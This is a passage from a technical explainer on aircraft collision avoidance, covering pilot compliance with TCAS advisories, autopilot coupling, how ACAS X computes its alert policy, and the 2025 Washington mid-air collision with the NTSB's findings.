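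An older American study described by Kuchar and Drumm found much the same. In the Boston area, only 13 percent of pilots' responses to climb commands were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes, and 24 percent were in the wrong direction.

Poor compliance does not usually lead to a collision, because most advisories do not involve a real threat. Drozdowski and Michalski wrote in 2020 that they could not determine whether wrong responses had made flying less safe, because there were too few serious cases. The later edition of the study, however, reports that aircraft passed with more vertical separation when crews followed the advisory than when they did not.

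### Why crews respond badly

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to follow advisories, so the explanations come from accidents, pilots' accounts and indirect evidence. Surprise is an obvious explanation because advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would experience one about every eight years.

Simulators can make up for some of this lack of experience, but the Tupolev crew had never practised responding to advisories in one because their airline's simulators did not have TCAS. They had learned the theory, passed a test and become familiar with the equipment in a parked aircraft. According to the airline, none of its pilots had ever received a real advisory. BFU considered the lack of simulator practice a disadvantage. The Boeing crew had practised in a simulator, and their captain began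 to descend within two seconds of the advisory.

Pilots may also ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft and believe they will not collide with it. This should happen more at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. Michalski and Drozdowski argue that their data contradict this explanation because compliance was also poor at high altitude. But 30 percent of responses to climb commands were in the wrong direction below 10,000 feet, compared with 9 percent above, which suggests the explanation may still be partly right. The difference does not prove that pilots were relying on what they saw, because many low-flying aircraft are descending to land and need more time to start climbing.

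Version 7.1 replaced "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", which should make misunderstanding rarer. But crews performed poorly in the European data, which the researchers assumed came entirely from aircraft with that version. Perhaps some crews did not hurry because they were about to level off anyway.

Another reason, the accidents suggest, is that crews find it hard to switch plans once they have started carrying one out. This would be difficult to fix with training, because the controller's order can come at any time.

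### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus's solution is to let the autopilot respond. The company introduced the function on the A380 in 2009 and later extended it to its other airliners. A traffic alert prepares the function. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot stops holding altitude, or leaves whatever other vertical mode it was in, and moves to a vertical speed that TCAS allows. It continues to follow the planned route horizontally. If TCAS strengthens, weakens or reverses the command, the autopilot changes its target vertical speed to match. When the conflict is over, it returns to the altitude the crew had selected.

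If a pilot is flying by hand, the same function moves the guidance bars on the main flight display to show how far to raise or lower the nose. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time and then fly the advisory themselves or refuse it, so they keep the final decision. But while the autopilot is engaged, the Airbus function follows the advisory by default, even if the crew freezes or hesitates, whereas ordinary TCAS relies on the crew to make the manoeuvre.

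A companion function reduces the number of advisories. If a traffic alert comes while the aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent earlier than usual. The reduction could be large, because nearly three-quarters of the commands assessed in the European study were to level off.

There is little direct evidence that coupling improves compliance. The European study found no significant differences between aircraft types, including the Airbus families. This is a weak test because older aircraft in a family may lack the function, and the study did not separate them from those that have it.

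The expected benefit is easier to estimate. An autopilot that responds after one second instead of five gives an aircraft about 100 feet more height in a standard climb. It also prevents misreadings and most excessive responses. Based on Kuchar and Drumm's simulations, the average risk ratio would be about 0.06 if one crew failed to respond in 20% of encounters, and about 0.024 if that fell to 2%.

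### Should every airliner have it?

The main argument for making coupling standard is that the rule ICAO adopted after Überlingen leaves pilots almost no discretion, so having them fly the manoeuvre mainly adds delay and mistakes. Coupling would also make version 7.1's reversals more dependable, because pilots can be reluctant to abandon a manoeuvre they have just begun.

However, pilots may need the little discretion they have left. They can disconnect the autopilot if a terrain or stall warning sounds. Wrong altitude data from the other aircraft are harder to deal with, since the pilots may have no sign of the error. But even when flying by hand, pilots would probably obey most commands based on wrong data, and the crews near Yaizu showed how unreliable a visual check can be.

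The reliability of the equipment is a more serious objection. BFU notes that an airliner carries only one TCAS computer, with no backup, and may fly for up to ten days with it out of order. That may be acceptable for a device that only instructs the pilot. Once it can move the aircraft, a false command can make it take control when it should not, so regulators have reason to demand more from the equipment and its sensors. Pilots may also watch less closely if the autopilot usually flies the manoeuvre, and get less practice for the times when it cannot.

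Coupling also has no direct effect when the autopilot is off. The Tupolev's pilot disconnected the autopilot's vertical control to follow the controller's order in the same second that TCAS commanded a climb, so the autopilot could not have flown the command. Guidance bars pointing upwards might have strengthened the copilot's case for climbing. On a modern airliner, the crew might instead have entered the new altitude and left the autopilot on. A coupled autopilot would then have climbed despite the controller's order.

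For new airliners, the arguments for coupling seem stronger, since the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and an autopilot would not make most of the recorded errors. The case for refitting old aircraft is weaker. Many of their autopilots were not designed to accept TCAS commands, and changing and certifying each type could be expensive compared with simulator training, which can also help crews flying by hand.

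## ACAS X: computing when to interrupt

Before a pilot or an autopilot can fly the escape, the equipment must choose when to command it. TCAS does this with hand-written rules, and nobody now knows the justification for some of them, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a Lincoln Laboratory report. The rules are also slow to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

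The designers of ACAS X instead set penalties for collisions and alerts, and a computer works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

### The model

The framework is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and chance partly determines what happens next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a penalty for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there.

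Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out an early version with five state variables:

- the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own, $h$
- one's own vertical speed, $\dot h_0$
- the other aircraft's vertical speed, $\dot h_1$
- the time until the aircraft have no horizontal separation, $\tau$
- the last advisory, with the seconds left until the pilot responds to it

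A climb or descent hardly affects the horizontal motion, so $\tau$ alone represents it, which keeps the problem small. The computer can handle only a finite grid of states. This grid has 21 values for each of the first three variables, 41 for $\tau$ and 23 for the advisory, or 8.7 million combinations. One more variable with 21 values would raise the total to 183 million.

The system can give no advisory, command a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, strengthen that command to 2,500, or reverse it. In this early model, the pilot responds exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a change. At all other times, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random, following a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, about a tenth of g. The model therefore produces a range of possible paths, with the most likely in the middle,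 whereas TCAS projects a single straight line.

The European radar data showed that a fixed delay is unrealistic. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a policy computed for one exact response can become less safe when pilots deviate from it. ACAS X therefore treats the delay as random too, with a pilot who has not yet responded having some chance of doing so each second.

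The 2011 model used these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second with no advisory | −0.0001 |

The last entry is a small reward that leads the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", except that they made the penalty for an alert small compared with the penalty for a near collision, and the penalty for a strengthening slightly smaller than the penalty for a reversal.

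### Working backwards from the collision

The computer finds the best action for each state by dynamic programming, working backward from the end of the encounter. When $\tau$ is zero, no decisions remain, and the penalty is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 0 otherwise.

The computer then moves back one second. For each state and each action, it adds the immediate cost of the action to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The action with the lowest total is the best one, and its total becomes the cost of that state. With these costs known, the computer can move back another second and do the same again. In symbols,

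$$J_k(s)=\min_a\left[\,C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

where $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ seconds to go, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$.

The method accounts for every possible path without listing them. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) notes that the possible paths outnumber the particles in the universe, yet a desktop computer finishes the calculation in about ten minutes. The result is a table of about 300 megabytes that lists the expected cost of each advisory in each state. In flight, the equipment only has to look up the costs once a second and choose the advisory with the lowest cost. A manufacturer can install new logic by loading a new table, without changing the code.

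### A two-step example

A small example shows how the calculation determines when to alert. Suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 100, the same ratio as in the 2011 model. Another aircraft may be on a collision course, and the system can alert the pilot now or wait one step. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat persists, meaning that the other aircraft does not turn away or level off by itself. If the threat persists, an alert now fails to prevent the collision 5 percent of the time, and an alert one step later fails 20 percent.

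An alert now always costs 100, and with probability $p$ it also carries a 5 percent risk of a collision:

$$100 + p \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 100 + 500p$$

If the system waits, it pays for the alert only if the threat persists, but the risk is then higher:

$$p\,(100 + 0.20 \times 10{,}000) = 2{,}100p$$

The two are equal when $1{,}600p = 100$, so waiting is better only when $p$ is below 6.25 percent.

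| Probability that the threat persists | Alert now | Wait one step | Never alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 21 | 100 |
| 5% | 125 | 105 | 500 |
| 6.25% | 131 | 131 | 625 |
| 20% | 200 | 420 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 350 | 1,050 | 5,000 |

The last column shows why the backward calculation matters. A system that compared only "alert now" with "never alert" would alert as soon as $p$ exceeded about 1 percent. Being able to alert later raises that threshold sixfold, because most apparent threats will have disappeared by then.

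Waiting does, however, lead to more collisions. In 1,000 encounters where $p$ is 5 percent, immediate alerts would mean 1,000 interruptions and 2.5 collisions, whereas waiting would mean 50 interruptions and 10 collisions. Waiting still has the lower total penalty, because 950 fewer alerts subtract 95,000 and 7.5 more collisions add only 75,000. The failure rates here are far higher than real ones, but any such system makes the same kind of trade-off.

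The threshold also depends heavily on the penalty for an alert. If the penalty is $c$, waiting is better when $p$ is below $c/(c+1{,}500)$, which is 0.7 percent when $c$ is 10 and 40 percent when $c$ is 1,000.

### Uncertain tracking

The table gives the costs for a known state, but the equipment never knows the state exactly. Altitude reports come in rounded steps, and bearings are poor. TCAS works from a single best estimate. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight for how likely it is, and averages the table's costs over them:

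$$\text{chosen action}=\arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$$

where $b(s)$ is the weight of state $s$.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the other aircraft will pass safely and a 40 percent chance that it won't. Staying silent has a penalty of 0 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, while alerting has a penalty of 0.01 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Weighted by probability, the average penalty is 0.020 for silence and 0.014 for an alert, so ACAS X would alert. A system that considered only the more likely outcome would stay silent.

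This shortcut assumes that the uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it ignores the value of any information an action would provide. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that it tends to fail when gathering information is a large part of the problem. That should matter little here, because telling a pilot to climb reveals hardly anything about where the other aircraft is.

Some requirements are hard to fit into the table, so ACAS X adds further penalties when it looks up an advisory. Katz and colleagues give the example of a penalty on descents near the ground. A very large penalty also rules out any advisory that conflicts with a coordination message from another aircraft, which lets ACAS X and TCAS work together. If several aircraft are close, the system looks up each one separately, finds each advisory's worst possible result, and picks the advisory whose worst result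 is least bad.

### When the best policy is silence

Engineers check the table by plotting the best action against relative altitude and time. When both aircraft are level, the plot shows an area where the system commands a climb and another where it commands a descent. Together, these areas have a notch at nearly equal altitudes, where the best action is to wait, even though TCAS would already have issued a command.

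In the notch, it is still unclear which aircraft will end up higher, and a command in the wrong direction would need a disruptive reversal. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

In one simulated encounter, an aircraft was 324 feet above another that was climbing towards it. TCAS projected the climb forward and commanded the upper aircraft to climb, then reversed the command ten seconds later. When the other aircraft levelled off and began to descend, the new command stopped working too, and the two passed 94 feet apart. The optimised logic waited 11 seconds longer than TCAS before its first command. It then commanded a descent, which had an expected cost of 0.012, against 0.013 for no command and 0.020 for a climb. It strengthened the command eight seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart.

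The plots also show that the system gives no alert just before a collision. In the 2011 model, no pilot reacts in under five seconds, so an alert in the last five seconds would add a penalty without preventing anything. This silence is dangerous in practice because some pilots react faster. The Boeing captain over Überlingen began to descend within two seconds. When the designers allowed for quick responses, the system kept alerting closer to the collision. Katz and colleagues still show a region where neither a climb nor a descent would help and the best action is not to alert, but its size depends on what the designers assume about pilots.

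The best command for an aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute may be to keep climbing, even when the other aircraft is slightly above it, because there is no longer time to stop climbing and pass underneath.

### Fifteen months of changing the costs

In their first test, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million head-on encounters. The optimised logic allowed three near collisions and TCAS allowed 169, although TCAS issued 44 percent more alerts. The comparison favoured the new logic because the simulated aircraft moved exactly according to the assumptions used to compute the table.

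A fairer test needs simulated aircraft that behave like real ones, so Lincoln Laboratory built a model of close encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical network generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and a second simulates how they move from there. Both preserve the links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Because near collisions are rare, engineers generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and then correct for this in the statistics. They also use reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

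Holland and colleagues used this model to measure safety, and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around US airports to measure the burden on pilots. They went through nine versions of the table in 15 months, changing the penalties each time.

The first version was safer than TCAS but behaved in ways pilots would not have accepted. It issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, and in one encounter it reversed its command ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 percent more often. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more commands to climb or descend, so the team added a penalty that grows with the change in vertical speed a command requires.

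The table shows how the last version compared with TCAS. Where there are two figures, Holland and colleagues give both.

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | −59% |
| Near collisions that the system causes | −50% |
| Near collisions that it fails to prevent | −66% |
| All advisories | −50% or −59% |
| Commands that require a climb or descent | −28% |
| Reversals | −65% or −68% |
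| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% |
| Strengthened advisories | +6% |

The risk ratio fell from 0.036 to 0.015. More than half of the remaining risk comes from near collisions that ACAS X causes, so reducing it further depends increasingly on avoiding harmful commands.

Much of the drop in alerts comes from fewer alerts during normal flying. More than 80 percent of TCAS advisories in the American data occurred during normal operations, and about half involved aircraft keeping 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions. The plots for two level aircraft 500 feet apart show that TCAS always alerts, while ACAS X does not alert at all.

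These gains probably overstate the advantage of ACAS X somewhat. TCAS had issued an advisory in every replayed encounter, so the set excluded cases where ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not. The simulations also used a standard model of how pilots respond. ACAS X tends to begin with a mild command and strengthen it if necessary, while TCAS often begins with a strong one and then weakens it. The ACAS X approach depends on crews following the second command, which European crews often failed to do.

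An earlier version of ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways because the designers had not included such approaches in their model. They later produced a separate table that a crew can select for one aircraft on the neighbouring approach, while the normal table still covers all other traffic.

### Flight tests

Two main rounds of flight tests covered 279 scripted encounters, according to Katz and colleagues. The crews always kept a safe distance, so the tests could not measure collision risk directly. Even 279 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. The flights let engineers check their simulations against real aircraft, hear what pilots thought of the alerts, and find several faults to correct.

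ACAS X then flew around the United States for nine months on unscripted flights as part of an operational evaluation. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. These faults were mostly outside the optimised table, but even the best policy in the model depends on the quality of the data it receives.

### From tables to neural networks

A table for vertical commands fits easily on modern hardware. Drones and helicopters may also need commands to turn, and the state for turn commands includes distance, bearing, relative heading and both speeds. With 21 values for each of these variables and the same numbers of times and advisories as before, the grid would have almost four billion states. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's costs using much less memory.

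Replacing the table with a neural network makes the logic harder to check. Between grid points in the table, ACAS X takes a weighted average of the surrounding entries, so if a climb scores better than a descent at every corner of a grid cell, it must also score better everywhere inside. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it only approximates the table and could differ from it at a point nobody has tested.

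Formal verification can close this gap. A verification program examines a whole range of inputs mathematically instead of trying them one by one. It can check, for example, that a network always recommends an upward advisory when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Katz and colleagues describe the compressed ACAS X tables as one of the first applications of neural-network verification and say they helped start the field.

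Such a proof covers only the property being checked, which must be stated carefully. For example, the best policy breaks the seemingly obvious rule "never climb towards an aircraft above you" when its own aircraft is already climbing and has no time to stop, so a network that reproduced the table perfectly would fail a check of that rule. A proof about the network also cannot show that the table's costs were sensible or that its model of pilots was accurate.

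Other researchers have trained a network directly by reinforcement learning, without using the table. Katz and colleagues think such methods are often brittle and in need of careful tuning.

### Variants and adoption

ACAS X is a family of systems that share a method but have different tables.

| Variant | Use | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners, as the replacement for TCAS | Vertical |
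| ACAS Xo | A mode of Xa for special procedures such as close parallel approaches | Vertical |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Vertical and horizontal |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft | Vertical and horizontal |

Airlines have been slow to get the new system. The FAA's approval standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. But *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation by Maggard (2023) of the FAA, reports that no manufacturer had applied for approval under the standard by September 2023.

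One likely reason is that Europe still required TCAS version 7.1, so an airliner with ACAS Xa could not have flown there. A regulation from the European Union (2025) now accepts either system, and FlightGlobal reports that it came into force on 10 March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines renew their avionics. That suggests a gradual change, since European and US rules permit ACAS Xa but don't require it. The FAA still allows three versions of TCAS, including one older than the version on the aircraft that collided over Überlingen.

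Pressure to move faster has grown since the Washington collision of January 2025. ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, reports in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) that the US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X. The board also wants ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in the controlled airspace around the busiest US airports once a standard exists. The European standards body EUROCAE (2026) released a draft of that standard for comment in March 2026. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes how NASA flew the system on a helicopter.

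### Who sets the costs?

The penalty assigned to an alert expresses, in principle, how many needless interruptions are worth one avoided near collision, but nobody started by choosing that number. Holland and colleagues describe a cycle in which experts looked at how the system behaved, listed what they disliked, and changed the penalties until the behaviour improved. ACAS X had to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, so the balance that earlier engineers had struck by hand became the minimum standard.

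Those with a say include the FAA, which funded the work, and the standards committees in the United States and Europe. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines, system designers, and pilots' and controllers' unions take part in these committees. Katz and colleagues do not list passengers, although regulators presumably represent them. Researchers have also tried to infer from stakeholders' preferences how much weight they give to safety and to fewer alerts, which is easier than asking them to rate numerically how bad a collision would be.

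Another way to avoid that number is to compute many tables with different alert costs and plot the risk of each against its alert rate. A committee can then set the level of safety it requires and choose the table that meets it with the fewest alerts. This seems the most honest procedure, because people can judge a collision rate or an alert rate much better than an abstract cost.

The 2011 ratio of 100 alerts to one near collision is not wildly different from what crews in Europe already put up with. By the rough estimate given earlier, they received about 1,700 TCAS advisories for each collision prevented. Fewer than one near collision in ten ends in a collision, so they received fewer than 170 advisories for each near collision prevented. Crews around Boston may have put up with ten times as many.

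The hardest penalty to justify is the one for an alert's long-term effect on pilots' trust. A pilot who has had several needless alerts may respond more slowly to the next, but the model treats each encounter separately. The penalty for each alert therefore has to account for this effect, but the designers had no direct measurement of it.

Maggard explains that the FAA's standard for ACAS Xa classes an equipment fault that causes a missing or incorrect advisory as "hazardous", and one that causes a false advisory only as "major", the next category down. Like the table, this ranking treats silence during a real threat as worse than a needless alert, but it does not establish how much worse. To keep pilots' confidence, the designers went as far as giving a second reversal infinite cost, so ACAS X will not command one even in the rare encounter where nothing else would prevent a collision.

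## The 2025 Washington collision and the altitudes where commands are switched off

TCAS and ACAS Xa stop issuing resolution advisories near the ground, however close another aircraft is. On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided at a height where these advisories are switched off, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS had detected the helicopter and was working as designed, but the jet was too low for it to command a climb.

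### The last two minutes

The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked the crew to circle to runway 33 instead. Controllers there often did this to make room for departures. The helicopter was a Black Hawk whose pilot was taking an annual test with night vision goggles. It was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a published helicopter route that crossed the approach to runway 33.

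The sequence below comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report. Heights are from the aircraft's radio altimeters.

| Seconds before collision | Jet | Helicopter | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | | | The controller points out the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away; the helicopter's instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks to keep clear by eye |
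| 30 | 500 ft | | The jet is turning onto its final approach |
| 26 | | | A conflict alert sounds in the control tower |
| 20 | | | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the jet |
| 19 | 448 ft | | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic"; the aircraft are about one nautical mile apart |
| 17 | | | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet |
| 15 | | 281 ft | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight |
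| 6 | 341 ft | 266 ft | The instructor asks the pilot to move left |
| 1 | 313 ft | | The jet's crew pull the nose up |
| 0 | | 278 ft | Collision |

The instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, and static had covered the word "circling" in the controller's first message. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Bramble, 2026) reports that only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals landed on runway 33. The crew therefore had little reason to expect a jet there. They also missed the instruction to pass behind the jet, because one of them pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking.

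The helicopter was nearly 80 feet above the route's 200-foot maximum. Its altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have believed they were within the limit. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from a jet landing on runway 33, which is no more than the altimeter error that crews accept in ground checks (AIN's *Task Group* (2026), on a review by the US National Academies).

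The NTSB mainly blamed failures in the earlier layers of protection. The FAA had placed the route too close to the approach and failed to act on years of warnings, and controllers relied too heavily on pilots to keep clear of each other by eye. The Board listed the limits of the collision avoidance equipment as a contributing factor.

### Nineteen seconds of warning

The traffic alert did not tell the jet's crew where to look, so they would have had to find the helicopter on the TCAS display, about a mile ahead and 200 feet below, and then look for it outside. For the next nine seconds, according to the NTSB, it was probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and manoeuvre clear. The helicopter emerged from the lights about ten seconds before the collision, too late by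 that estimate for the crew to avoid it.

The pilots had almost no time to search anyway. The captain was turning by hand to line up with a short runway in gusty wind, while the first officer was checking the approach and probably watching another airplane take off across their path. When investigators recreated the approach and the alert in a simulator, both pilots in the simulator rated their workload at 7 out of 10, which counts as intolerable on that scale. They thought the real flight would have been harder.

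PSA, following FAA guidance, did not allow its crews to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. The jet's crew could also hear the controller ask the helicopter's pilots about a "CRJ", the jet's type, and approve the pilots' request to keep clear by eye. If the jet's crew were listening, this would have suggested to them that the helicopter would avoid them.

The lack of a command may also have been falsely reassuring. Above the cut-off altitude, a resolution advisory follows a traffic alert if the threat grows, so a pilot can take some comfort from hearing nothing more. Below it, no advisory is given even if a collision is seconds away. The display then shows "TA ONLY", but only one of five PSA pilots asked by investigators knew the cut-off altitude.

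### The cut-off heights

TCAS withdraws its commands in stages as an aircraft descends. The altitude limits are 200 feet higher during a climb, so an aircraft flying near one does not keep switching between modes.

| What TCAS stops issuing | Descending, below | Climbing, below |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to descend faster | 1,350 ft | 1,550 ft |
| Commands to descend | 1,000 ft | 1,200 ft |
| All resolution advisories | 900 ft | 1,100 ft |
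| Spoken traffic alerts | 400 ft | 600 ft |

Below the last limit, spoken alerts are off, but the word "TRAFFIC" still appears on the pilots' main display. Flight 5342 received its spoken alert 48 feet above that limit. It was descending at about eight feet a second, so if the alert had come six seconds later, the crew would not have heard it.

According to Wagner (2026), a companion presentation of the same title, the limits are a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers first set them, aircraft waiting to take off were triggering resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. The limits stayed the same even though newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these advisories much easier to prevent.

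Commands to descend carry a more basic risk of flying the aircraft into the ground, which probably explains why TCAS withdraws them first. TCAS has no terrain map, so it cannot check whether there is room below. At the standard descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft at 1,000 feet reaches the ground in 40 seconds. At the faster rate of 2,500 feet per minute, an aircraft at 1,350 feet reaches it in 32 seconds.

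A command to climb is safer, but on final approach it usually means abandoning the landing. The crew must add power, retract the flaps and landing gear, and rejoin the traffic around the airport. Frequent unnecessary climb commands would create new risks.

The conflict alert in the Washington tower illustrates the problem of too many alarms. It was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and research cited by the NTSB classifies 81 to 87 percent of such alerts as nuisances. The alert for the two aircraft that collided sounded seven seconds before the TCAS alert. The controller, who was talking to another helicopter, responded to the conflict alert after about six seconds by asking the Army crew a question. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert from the controller, with the other aircraft's position and firm instructions, could have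 let either crew avert the collision.

### What other equipment would have done

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varying tracking errors. The Board also worked out what the crews would have received from ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position at least once a second. ADS-B Out sends these broadcasts, and ADS-B In receives them and can show pilots nearby traffic.

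| Equipment | First warning before collision | Change in risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, as on the jet | 19 s | (baseline) |
| TCAS with commands down to 300 ft | | Down more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa with present limits | 27 s | No command issued |
| ACAS Xa with commands down to 300 ft | | Down more than 90% |
| Draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet | | Down more than 50% |
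| ADS-B In with spoken alerts on the jet | 59 s | Not estimated |
| Traffic app on the helicopter crew's tablets | 48 s | Not estimated |

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew eight more seconds but still no command, because both systems switch off commands below the same altitude. Lowering that altitude would have reduced the risk much more. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, could help without any change on the jet, but the draft design stops alerting below 200 feet. The laboratory expected a much larger benefit if that limit fell to 100 feet.

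The reductions depend on pilots obeying commands. The simulated crews ignored traffic alerts and followed every first command after five seconds. At the lowest altitudes where TCAS issues commands, it usually does so 15 seconds before a predicted collision. If it had told the jet's crew to climb at that point and they had begun the standard climb five seconds later, the jet would have crossed the helicopter's path about 260 feet higher than it did. With a ten-second delay, the difference would have been just under 100 feet. Given how poorly European crews followed climb commands, the slower response is quite plausible for pilots who were already overloaded.

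The simulations also covered only one encounter, which was known to end in a collision. They indicate that a lower cut-off would probably have helped that night, but not how many safe landings it would interrupt.

ADS-B In would have given the longest warning. The first alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", would have come 40 seconds before the alert the crew received, and a second would have come 35 seconds before the collision. Both would have told the pilots where to look. But the helicopter would still have been hard to see against the city lights, and under FAA guidance, ADS-B In displays are not for collision avoidance unless certified for it. The main benefit of the alerts would have been to give the pilots time to ask the controller what the helicopter was doing.

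The helicopter crew already had a form of ADS-B In on tablets that they normally strapped to their thighs. Army pilots did not usually look at the tablets on low-level flights along the Washington routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. The app also switched off spoken alerts below 250 feet. The helicopter was nine feet above that cut-off at the time of the simulated alert.

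### Recommendations and the law on ADS-B In

Besides the move to ACAS X, the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue traffic alerts and commands at lower heights and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. The Board also wants spoken traffic alerts to give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and cockpit displays to show which way that aircraft is heading.

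These changes will take time. According to the NTSB, no ACAS Xa system was in operation in January 2026, so the replacement of TCAS that the International Federation of Airworthiness describes can only just have begun. No manufacturer had ACAS Xa hardware available for the type of jet that crashed.

ADS-B In could spread sooner, because suitable equipment already exists for many aircraft. American Airlines has fitted it to more than 300 Airbus A321s. The US has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, but has never required aircraft to receive the broadcasts. As late as November 2024, the FAA told the NTSB that the existing rules were adequate. After the collision, an FAA official testified that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is required. The NTSB recommends this requirement, with audible alerts, for both civil and military aircraft.

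The Army helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out because its transponder had the wrong settings. The NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the accident, since the jet could not have received the signal. A jet equipped with ADS-B In would have received the helicopter's position anyway, because ground stations rebroadcast the positions of aircraft that radar is tracking.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which called for wider use of ADS-B In, as ALPA reports. On 18 November 2026, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (Noëth, 2026) reported a bipartisan agreement in principle between the House and Senate to require ADS-B In on aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out. The agreement does not yet oblige anyone to install it, because both chambers still have to pass the same text. The deadlines and exemptions in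 that text, especially those for military flights, will determine how much it changes.

The earlier layers still need work. The FAA removed the relevant part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. But according to AIN, the National Academies committee found that Washington controllers assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations in November 2026.

### Commands about aircraft that were not there

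On the morning of 1 March 2025, a month after the collision, TCAS alerted several crews approaching the same airport to nearby aircraft that did not exist. Some of the alerts were resolution advisories. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz attributed them to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service and the Navy were testing nearby. He said the FAA had warned both agencies beforehand about possible interference.

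In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that false radio signals could make non-existent aircraft appear on TCAS displays and might trigger unwanted advisories, although it thought this unlikely outside a laboratory. The weakness is hard to remove because TCAS has to accept replies from other aircraft's transponders, including very old ones.

False advisories are more troublesome because of the rule, adopted after Überlingen, that crews must follow an advisory even when the controller contradicts it. When an advisory is false, the controller may be the only person who knows there is no other aircraft, but the crew should still obey TCAS.

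More ADS-B In would help only partly. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X checks ADS-B positions by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder before using them for collision avoidance. The simpler traffic displays in private aircraft rely on the broadcasts alone, but a false target on one of them is less dangerous because it makes the pilot look outside and does not command a climb or descent.

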